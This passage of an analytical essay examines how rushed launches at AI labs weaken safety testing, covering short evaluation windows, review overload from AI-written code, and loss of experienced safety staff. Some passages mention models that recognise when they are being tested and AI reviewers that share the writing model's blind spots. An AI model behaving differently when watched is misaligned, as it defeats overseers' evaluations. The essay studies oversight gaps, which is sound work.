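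Starting safety tests during training would give testers more time without delaying a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In November it signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and METR is to examine the company's largest training run of its kind (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

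Four months is about twenty times as long as SecureBio had with Astra. But these first assessments cover training and internal use, so they don't guarantee that anyone will have more time to examine the finished version of the next model.

### Whether automation can replace the lost days

When the Financial Times reported that testing had shrunk to days, OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is partly right. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 10,000. A tester who looks at 1,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, while a program can run 30,000 overnight, which raises the chance to 95 percent. The program can also retry every known trick for getting past a model's safeguards on each new version, tedious work that people under pressure would be tempted to skip.

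The 95 percent figure holds only if the program recognises the behaviour. Programs that sort transcripts, which are often AI models themselves, are best at finding what they are told to look for, and they are a poor substitute for a person who notices unexpected behaviour.

Automation speeds up some steps of an evaluation much more than others. Suppose a full evaluation takes 20 working days: five to run the tests, four to read the transcripts, and 11 for repairs, elicitation, follow-up and writing. If software runs the tests and reads the transcripts ten times as fast, those nine days shrink to about one, and the total falls to about 12. But if the launch date allows only five days, the staff still have about four days for 11 days' work. Labs can finish that work sooner by assigning more people, since one group can write while another makes repairs. They can also use AI for the repairs,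 as Anthropic did, but someone then has to check the changes.

As models improve, the easily automated tests also become less informative. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a sign that a model might be able to replace a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do the job. More weeks of using the model might have made those employees better informed, but faster computers would not have. Some models now also recognise when they are being tested, so running more automated tests may show only how they behave in tests.

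Even with a perfect set of automated tests, people have to investigate the odd results, and they can't start until those results come in. If an odd result takes three days to investigate, testers with a 20-day window can investigate anything they find in the first 17 days, while testers with a four-day window can investigate only what they find on the first day. Unless someone postpones the launch, anything they find later is reported as unexplained or left out.

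Labs could show how much short testing periods matter by publishing when testers made each serious discovery about past models. If testers made nearly all of them in the first few days, short periods would miss little. There is little public evidence, but a person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

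## Code review when there is more to read than reviewers can handle

Engineers make many changes to the software around a model before its launch, and at most companies a colleague has to approve each one. Approving a change takes one click, whether the reviewer has read it for an hour or for ten seconds. If changes arrive faster than she can read them, she can let them wait, read faster, or approve some unread. Those are her options even when she is well rested, and close to a launch date she will find it hard to let anything wait.

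### What reviewers catch, and how fast they can read

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three-quarters had no effect on what the software visibly did, and fixing them only made the code easier to understand and change. A change that accidentally disconnects a safety filter is the less common kind of defect, one that affects what the software visibly does.

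Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s, had a team of four prepare separately and then go through the code together at about 150 lines an hour. He limited meetings to two hours, and to two a day, because teams found fewer errors when they went on longer. A team could therefore inspect at most 600 lines a day, and preparation took additional time. Most companies now use a lighter kind of review, in which a colleague reads the change alone when she has time. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* points out that even this lighter review is easy to ignore when schedules are tight.

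The most widely quoted limits on review speed come from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. It studied 50 developers at Cisco who used its tool for ten months, ending in May 2006, and collected data on 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. A summary of the study, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. The average review in the study covered almost 1,300 lines, so either a few very large reviews raised the average or the developers often ignored limits like these. According to the blogger Conley, reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases.

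The exact thresholds deserve less trust than the general advice to read slowly. SmartBear found that reviewers caught about 15 defects an hour in almost all circumstances. Conley doubted this because he expected the rate to depend on the code and the reviewer's experience. If the rate is constant, someone reading 200 lines an hour finds 75 defects per 1,000 lines, and someone reading 500 finds 30. The number falls smoothly as speed rises, with no sudden drop at 400 lines an hour. Some of the link between slow reading and finding more defects may also have other causes. Writing up defects takes time, so finding many slows a reviewer down, and simple changes are both quicker to read and less likely to contain defects.

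Better evidence on speed comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009), which analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which they review their own work and keep records of it. Review speed significantly affected how many defects they removed, even after the analysis accounted for each developer's ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code, so even at that recommended speed they may have missed nearly half. A colleague reviewing the same code might find more or fewer.

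In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues examined whether code review reduces the defects that reach users. They studied four releases of three large open-source projects and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after each release. In two of the four releases, components with a larger share of reviewed changes had significantly fewer defects. But components with every change reviewed still had defects. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, they made up 87 percent of the components with defects, close to their 90 percent share of all components.

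How people reviewed the changes mattered more consistently. Among fully reviewed components, those with many changes that nobody had discussed had more defects in all three releases with enough data. Haste, defined as approval faster than 200 lines an hour, was significantly linked to defects in only one. That is weak support for speed limits, but the measure is crude. The researchers couldn't see how long anyone spent reading, so they used the time from upload to approval. A reviewer who ignores a change for a day and then skims it for two minutes isn't counted as hasty.

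### The arithmetic of a full queue

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people who review code at a large multinational software company. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing, so two hours a day is a realistic allowance.

A reviewer who reads 300 lines of code an hour for two hours a day can read 600 lines a day. If her colleagues write 400 lines a day, she has time to spare. If their output doubles to 800, she must read 400 lines an hour or leave a quarter of the code unread.

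She could also read for two hours and 40 minutes, and a company in crunch may be able to find the extra time. But longer hours help only if the added time goes to reviewing. If everybody works 50 percent longer and divides the time as before, the authors write 1,200 lines a day and the reviewer reads 900, so a quarter still goes unread. In practice, reviewing would probably get a smaller share of the time, because most reviewers also write code and a launch gives them more of it to finish.

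She can also let the work wait, but delays grow much faster than workload. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. If one reviewer handles them all, the average time from a change's arrival to its approval is

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

If a reviewer can handle ten changes a day and receives eight, each change takes half a day on average to get through review. At 9.5 changes a day it takes two days, so a 19 percent rise in workload quadruples the delay. At 9.9 the average is ten days, and above ten the queue keeps growing.

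Reading slightly faster shortens the queue a lot. With 9.5 changes arriving a day, the reviewer can bring the delay back down to half a day by handling 11.5 changes a day instead of ten, or 15 percent more. Her colleagues will notice the shorter wait, but she and they will be unaware of the defects she missed.

Real queues differ from this model in ways that mostly make launches worse. Changes tend to come in bursts before a deadline, which lengthens the wait even if the average number of changes per day stays the same. Companies can shorten the wait by organising queues better. If two reviewers who each receive 9.5 changes a day shared a single queue, each change would take about one day instead of two, because neither reviewer would sit idle while the other had a backlog. This works only if both understand all of the code. A lab could also move changes to safeguards to the front of the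 queue, but only if somebody recognises them as such.

Reviewers can't postpone reading the transcripts of a model's tests when the launch date is fixed. Suppose staff choose 300 transcripts averaging 10,000 words, which is not unusually long for a model that has worked on a task for hours. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 200 hours to read them. Five people doing nothing else could finish in a week of five eight-hour days, and two people would get through 40 percent in that time.

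### What radiologists miss

Like code reviewers, radiologists look through many mostly unremarkable records for the few that matter, and hospitals can often find out later what they missed. In a small 2015 experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and then about twice as fast. Their rate of major errors rose from about 10 percent of cases to about 27 percent. In 2018, Hanna and colleagues analysed 2.9 million examinations and found that errors were more common late in long shifts and on shifts with heavier workloads. The busiest shifts may also have had the hardest cases, but the 2015 experiment avoids that problem because it varied reading speed directly.

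Rare findings are easier to miss than common ones. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms showing known cancers to the ordinary workload of a screening clinic, where fewer than one in 100 women has cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When they read the same cases in a test where half the women had cancer, they missed 12 percent. Someone who has looked at 200 normal images in a row probably expects the next one to be normal too.

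Not every study finds that reading a lot makes people worse at it. In England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a randomised trial covering almost 1.2 million women, whose mammograms were each read independently by two people. In half of the batches, the second reader read the images in a different order from the first, so that if both tired towards the end, they would be weakest on different images. This made no difference to the number of cancers found. The readers were experienced and set their own pace through fairly short batches. Together, these studies suggest that a heavy reading load does the most harm when people have to speed up, especially if they are looking for something rare.

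Both conditions apply to reading transcripts before a launch. Radiologists have trained for years on images of tumours, while someone looking for signs that a model is hiding its abilities may have only a handful of examples to learn from, so the task is harder in that respect. The comparison with radiology is weaker for code review, because a reviewer can run the code or ask its author questions.

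### Code written by AI

AI programming tools now let programmers double their output in a few months, which they couldn't do until recently. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure how closely anyone read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He is only one researcher and may still check the code in other ways, but he works at the kind of company where unread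 code could matter most.

The most detailed evidence on what happens to reviewers comes from outside the AI labs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. By the end of the study period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, though AI probably caused only part of it. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, they attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to the tools.

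The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because volume had tripled, the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

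The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent, while about half of all changes still received an approval without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout the study but roughly doubled the number of silent approvals. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading of a good change, but this pattern is what one would expect if each person has a fairly fixed amount of attention and the extra work receives little of it. McIntosh and colleagues linked this kind of review without discussion to more defects.

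Bodkin and colleagues found something similar in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 percent. Human reviewers still looked at about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, as they had before. But their comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46 percent of the earlier rate on those changes and to 36 percent on changes with signs of AI use. Multiplying these figures suggests, very roughly, that reviewers wrote as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. Part of the decline in comments per line may be harmless, because AI tools can write long-winded code and AI reviewers may already have dealt with the small points.

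*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found evidence in the opposite direction in public projects where AI agents submit whole pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for changes written by people. Developers may have trusted the agents too much at first and then learned better. But in 40.1 percent of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the one who had told the agent to write it, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written changes. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether this person counts as an independent reviewer.

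### What reviewers say about the work

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, conducted in July and August 2026, 56 percent of respondents agreed that review was more mentally draining than before AI-assisted coding, and 24 percent disagreed. Forty-seven percent said they now did less thorough reviews than they wanted more often, and 19 percent said less often. Forty-two percent felt pressure to review faster more often, and 13 percent less often. In one of the 24 interviews that preceded the survey, a developer said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review".

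Only about 9 percent of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who find review exhausting may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also compared the present with their memories of the time before AI tools. Their answers are weak evidence about lost sleep, because reading too many changes can exhaust someone who slept well.

Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly from what they knew of its author, such as how often that person's code worked. The interviews describe the loss of this guide, which review counts don't capture. One interviewee said that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because he can't tell how much the author understood. In the survey, 49 percent said that authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26 percent said less often. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed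 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that reviewers don't reject AI-written code on principle, but want evidence that a person has tested the change, can answer questions about it and will maintain it. Without that evidence, the reviewer has to do the author's checking as well as her own.

Studies differ on how much extra work each AI-written change causes. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to the merge. The number of changes adds more to reviewers' workload than the extra work on each one.

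This burden doesn't depend much on long hours. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load doubled, but developers worked only about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside office hours rose modestly, from 7 to 11 percent. A lab could therefore abolish crunch and still have overloaded reviewers. If it kept crunch, those reviewers would be tired as well.

### What a flat revert rate can show

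The best evidence against the worry comes from the same company. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, fell slightly as a share of all changes. They should have risen if reviewers had been approving bad code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, engineers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The share of changes that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

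This makes it unlikely that the decline in human review let through much code that broke the product. It also fits the finding that three-quarters of the defects reviewers catch don't affect what users see. A company can probably miss many of those defects for a year or so before anybody outside notices.

The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 40 percent while all changes rose 80 percent, so the share of changes reverted fell even though the number of reverts grew. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, and the researchers could not tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones. They also note that reverts do not capture incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain, and conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

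The revert rate is nearly useless for detecting a rise in safety-critical defects. Suppose a lab merges 100,000 changes in a year and ordinarily reverts 2,000 of them, or 2 percent. Poorer review then doubles the number of changes that weaken a safeguard from 10 to 20. Even if engineers notice and revert every one, total reverts rise only to 2,010, or 2.01 percent. If they notice none of them, the rate doesn't rise at all. Engineers revert a change when something visibly breaks, and the product keeps working when a filter stops blocking dangerous requests.

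Adding an AI reviewer could reduce the total number of defects that get through review while letting through more of the kind it can't recognise. Suppose there are 100 defects, five of which the AI reviewer can't recognise, perhaps because the model that wrote the code has the same blind spot. A careful human who catches 60 percent of everything misses 38 ordinary defects and two of those five. The company then adds the AI reviewer, which catches 80 percent of the ordinary defects. The human, who trusts it and has twice as much to read, catches only 10 percent of what is left. About 17 ordinary defects now get through instead of 38, so managers can reasonably be pleased, but four or five of the kind the AI misses get through instead of two.

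Nobody has published the real proportions, and they may be more favourable. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 percent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent said it had made them worse. People who used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, although they may have turned to it because they were already behind. A lab can also tell an AI reviewer to look for particular safety faults. The risk is greatest where a lab relies on the same model to write and review code, much as Anthropic relied on Opus 4.6 to help repair its own tests.

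A lab would learn more from a direct test of whether reviewers catch changes that weaken safeguards than from any of these rates. It could plant such changes in the ordinary review queue and count how many the human and AI reviewers stop, both in a quiet month and in the week before a launch. Engineers would have to make sure that no planted change could reach the product, and reviewers might resent the exercise.

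In addition to checking code, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts choose a piece of work and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the lab would have to pause any release that depends on it until somebody can. A small sample is enough to detect a widespread problem. When a share p of the work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

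No lab has tried such an audit, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. People who understand a change can still overlook a mistake in it, so an audit can't replace careful reading. But it would give managers a number that, unlike the count of merged changes, gets worse when reviewers stop reading.

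## Who leaves, who stays and what safety teams lose

An engineer who helped build a safety test can often see at once that a proposed change would ruin it. A colleague who joined last month would have to work that out, and probably won't have time in the week before a launch. Long hours can deprive a lab of experienced engineers by putting some candidates off applying and wearing down some staff until they leave. Both effects are plausible, but most of the well-known departures from AI companies had other causes, or several at once.

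### Who accepts the hours

A job advertised at 70 hours a week in the office rules out most people who have to collect a child from school or look after a sick parent. Using survey data that followed American workers over time, Youngjoo Cha showed in 2013 that mothers in male-dominated occupations were more likely to leave those occupations if they worked 50 hours a week or more. She found no such effect for men or for women without children. Software engineering is a male-dominated occupation, and 50 hours is at the low end of what AI lab staff report.

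Employers sometimes want this sorting. In *Rat Race Redux* (1996), the economists Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor studied large law firms, which couldn't directly observe a junior lawyer's commitment and used long hours as a sign of it. Many of the lawyers would have preferred a shorter week to a pay rise, but asking for shorter hours risked making them look uncommitted, so they worked longer than they wanted to. AI labs that admire 90-hour weeks may have the same problem.

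It's less clear that long hours also drive away cautious people. Someone who refuses a 90-hour week may also be someone who would refuse to sign off a hurried test. But people who are frightened of AI may accept terrible hours because of that fear, and some of the most worried researchers in the field work at labs with punishing sprints. Nobody has compared the caution of people who join these labs with that of people who turn them down.

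Selection could reduce some of the harm from fatigue, because some people cope with sleep loss better than others. A lab that attracts them will suffer less from short nights than you would expect from average results. But candidates volunteer for long hours based on their own judgement of how well they cope, which is unreliable.

### What an experienced colleague knows

Suppose a hacking test gives a model 30 attempts at each task because the engineer who chose that number once watched a model fail 23 times and succeed on the 24th. Without that history, the number looks arbitrary. A year after she leaves, her successor is short of time before a launch and cuts it to ten. The test runs three times as fast, and the scores look reassuring. He would probably have kept the 30 attempts if she had written down her reason or were still there to ask.

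The American nuclear weapons programme had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the 1980s manufacturing process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Restarting production took years. Engineers eventually worked out that the old process had depended on an impurity, which the original makers hadn't known was important, so keeping those people would have helped but might not have been enough.

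AI labs should be better placed, because software projects keep a history of every change and careful engineers can add their reasons. But a team in crunch may skip these notes, since they make no difference to the current launch. Short service at a lab doesn't necessarily mean inexperience. *The Pragmatic Engineer* found that Anthropic hires most often from Google, followed by Meta and Stripe. These hires may have run large systems for years and know how software fails in general, but they don't know why this lab's tests look the way they do.

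When people change employers, much of their general knowledge stays in the industry. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports that, according to the analysis company Zeki, 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. A safety researcher who moves between labs may make the new one safer by about as much as she makes the old one less safe.

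### How growth dilutes experience

Departures are only one reason why a lab may have few people who remember earlier launches. If a share a of the staff leaves each year and headcount grows by a share g, then

share of staff with at least t years' service = ((1 − a) ÷ (1 + g))^t.

If a company's headcount grows by a fraction g each year and a fraction a of its staff leaves each year, it had 1 ÷ (1 + g)^t times its present headcount t years ago, and a fraction (1 − a)^t of those people are still there. With a fifth of the staff leaving each year, 64 percent of the people at a company that isn't growing have been there for at least two years. If headcount doubles every year, only 16 percent have. Each of those veterans has about five newer colleagues to advise, while the company that isn't growing has almost two veterans for every newcomer.

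In the fast-growing company, halving the departure rate to 10 percent would raise the share of veterans only from 16 to 20 percent. Halving the growth rate would raise it to 28 percent. A lab worried about lost knowledge may therefore gain more from hiring slowly than from persuading people to stay. But hiring also shortens reviewers' queues, so slower growth has a downside for safety too.

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through its own database. Fortune (2025) reported that, by SignalFire's figures, Anthropic kept 80 percent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering headcount at 152 percent for Anthropic, 97 percent for OpenAI and 27 percent for DeepMind. Putting both sets of figures into the formula gives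 a rough estimate for each lab.

| Lab | Two-year retention | Yearly growth | Estimated share with two years' service | Share if nobody had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 152% | 13% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 97% | 17% | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 27% | 48% | 62% |

Anthropic has the best retention of the three but probably the smallest share of experienced staff. Even if nobody had ever resigned, about five in six of its researchers and engineers would have joined within the last two years.

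By the same formula, half of Anthropic's technical staff have been there for less than about eight months. In November 2026, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated a median tenure of roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. He also based his estimate on the company's age and growth, so it does not independently confirm the first. Anthropic has not published a figure.

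These estimates could be well off. The retention figures date from 2025, and the growth rates are averages over several years, during which growth may have varied a lot. Zeki relied on public information, which probably misses some people. SignalFire's measure is also ambiguous. Fortune describes it as the retention of people hired over the last two years, while The Pragmatic Engineer describes it as the share who stay for two years. If Fortune is right, someone hired a month earlier counts as retained, and true two-year retention is lower. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for a reliable assessment.

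Zeki's count of hires per departure provides a rough check on SignalFire's retention figures. If a company hires r people for each one who leaves and its headcount grows by a fraction g over the year, departures as a share of starting headcount are g ÷ (r − 1). Anthropic's 22 hires per departure in 2025 imply that about 7 percent left in the year, and OpenAI's 5.7 imply about 21 percent. SignalFire's figures imply 11 and 18 percent, which are reasonably close. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9 percent.

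None of these sources separates safety staff from other employees. A small evaluation team can lose most of its institutional knowledge when three people resign in one spring, while the company-wide average barely changes.

### Why people left

Lilian Weng gave the clearest public account of leaving because of overwork. She co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and stepped down in late July 2026. In a note quoted by The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, she wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her beyond what her health could "sustain physically". She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and she felt guilty when she tried to rest while the company sprinted to release its first open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download).

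Within two days, news broke that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. She had said she wanted a more predictable job with clearer limits, and a specialist role at a large company may well be one. But OpenAI staff have described 80-hour weeks, so her move is evidence that exhaustion can make someone leave a company without leaving the industry.

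Most of her colleagues who left seem to have done so for reasons other than crunch. By May, 13 of the company's 42 founding members had gone, as Meta and OpenAI offered very large pay packages. Some returned to OpenAI together in January, and *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described this as a cutthroat struggle for talent.

Two other executives stepped back for their health in 2026, and reporters often mention them alongside Weng. Fidji Simo left a senior full-time role at OpenAI because of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that causes palpitations and fainting. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, became an adviser after a diagnosis of Lyme disease. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article, presents all three as people whose health suffered because of the AI race.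 Neither Simo's case nor Yang's shows that work caused the illness, and Lyme disease comes from tick bites. Long hours may still make a chronic illness harder to live with, and may lead someone who could otherwise manage it to stop work.

Money and frustration explain more of the departures from DeepMind than long hours do. Five current and former employees told Fortune that rivals were offering cash and shares, that morale had sunk, and that people were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race. Researchers who had joined for open-ended science also disliked working on products and waiting for permission to publish. The employees did not list long hours as a reason, and many of those who left went to labs whose staff report working more than the 60 hours a week Sergey Brin recommended.

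When safety researchers resign in public, the usual explanation is disagreement. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that warned of a world "in peril". He gave no specific reason, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Shorter hours would presumably not have kept either of them, but Anthropic still lost the leader of a safety team.

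### xAI in the winter of 2026

Nearly all of these causes were present at xAI within a few months. By February 11, six of its 12 co-founders had left, and at least six other researchers had gone in the preceding weeks. Two of the co-founders left that week, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). More may have left since. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists another co-founder, Ross Nordeen, among Anthropic's recent recruits.

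Musk described the departures as part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", which had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". Tangermann reports that the former employees who complained about carelessness also blamed xAI's failure to overtake its rivals, and that one called safety a "dead org" there. According to The Decoder, several of the people who left were using money from xAI's merger with SpaceX to start their own companies.

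These accounts could all be true of different people. Musk had an interest in making resignations look like his own decision, and the anonymous former staff had reasons to make their departures look principled. Neither side blamed the hours, so the departure of half the founders is weak evidence that xAI's long working weeks drive people away.

xAI may also have fired a safety critic. Devin Kim, a former engineer, claims in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while it developed Grok, and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). If his allegations are accurate, xAI lost a safety-minded engineer for a reason unrelated to fatigue, which would not show up in a survey of burnout.

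### Stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute

The evidence closest to safety testing comes from outside the labs, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, often before their release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had gone on leave because of stress. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the report, attributes this to four people familiar with the matter and adds that some staff had received counselling. *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account in Kommersant, mentions a demanding schedule of tests on unreleased models and fears about how quickly the technology was spreading and improving.

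If the schedule caused much of the harm, a lab's launch date can exhaust people who don't work there. Staff at the institute can't move the date, and every absence leaves fewer people to test the next model. Limiting hours inside the labs would not help them, but giving them earlier access to the models would.

But the two causes are hard to separate. A tester who believes a model could be catastrophic may be unable to sleep no matter how much time she has to test it. A former employee also blamed the culture and management that can develop when people believe they are working on the world's most important problem. Neither account includes working hours, the number of people on leave or the usual rate of stress leave in comparable jobs. The report is good evidence that some testers were in distress, but weak evidence of how much of that distress the timetable caused.

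### Overtime, burnout and quitting

Research in other professions supports a link between long hours and quitting. Stimpfel, Sloane and Aiken (2012) studied hospital nurses in four American states. Nurses who worked shifts of ten hours or more were up to two and a half times as likely as those on shorter shifts to be burned out, to be dissatisfied with their jobs and to intend to leave. Yet more than 80 percent of the nurses said they were satisfied with how their hospitals scheduled work. Surveys asking AI lab staff whether they like their schedules may be similarly misleading.

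The study compared nurses at a single point in time, so it can't show that the shifts caused the burnout, and many people who intend to leave never do. Moen, Kelly and colleagues (2017) found stronger evidence in a randomised trial in the technology division of a large American company. Some groups of employees got more control over when and where they worked, and their managers were trained to support their lives outside work. Over almost three years, fewer of these employees quit than in the groups that carried on as before. The programme didn't set out to shorten the week, which suggests that control over working hours matters as well as their number. Even someone working 50 hours a week loses that control when a launch date moves twice in a fortnight.

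Yet some of the labs with the longest reported hours retain their staff well. Anthropic staff have described sprints of 90 hours a week, and Anthropic leads the retention figures. In August 2026 the recruiter Jeff Christian ranked American technology companies by how hard it is to poach their employees. He put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI third, ahead of Google DeepMind, according to the Thai news site RYT9. He relied more on interviews than on counts of departures, but his ranking is evidence against the idea that long hours reliably drive employees away.

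People may stay at labs despite long hours because those who hate such hours never joined. Money is another possible reason. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that new recruits are coming for the money and not the mission. Employees who hold shares they can't yet sell also have a strong reason to put up with another sprint. These employees may be burned out but still count as retained.

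Good retention can end abruptly. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its longest-serving employees are likely to hold the most valuable shares, and they are also the few who remember why the older tests exist.

### Whether dissent leaves too

The standard account of how people respond when an organisation gets worse is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that they can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses the complaints that might have made it improve. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained most loudly sent their goods by road instead.

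AI researchers can change jobs unusually easily because rival labs compete to hire them. By Hirschman's argument, this should leave the labs with fewer critics. But he also said that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave. A company that would struggle to replace its head of testing has good reason to listen to her. Loyalty also matters, because people attached to an organisation try harder to change it before they give up.

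Losing even a few critics can greatly weaken a team's scrutiny of its test results. Suppose three of a team's ten testers habitually question surprisingly low scores, and the lab assigns each such score to two testers chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the three sees it is 53 percent. If two of the three resign and the lab replaces them with people who take scores at face value, the chance falls to 20 percent. The team would still have ten people running the same tests, so no one could detect the change from its records.

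Not all critics leave, and departures can also encourage the people who remain. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could destroy humanity, two current employees publicly agreed with him (Fortune, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By October, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for a bigger say on safety (*OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within*, International Business Times, 2026).

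xAI may be different. One of the former employees who spoke to The Verge said that "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." He had already gone when he said it, and those who stay may see things differently, but if he is right, the company has discouraged voice and left its critics with only exit.

Most of the public dissent concerns how fast the industry should move. Signing a petition about that is easier than telling a tired team that one of its tests is invalid and the launch has to wait. To object to a test, someone has to know it well enough to be sure and expect to stay at the company long enough to care what happens afterwards.

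## Whether devotion to a mission is compatible with careful safety work

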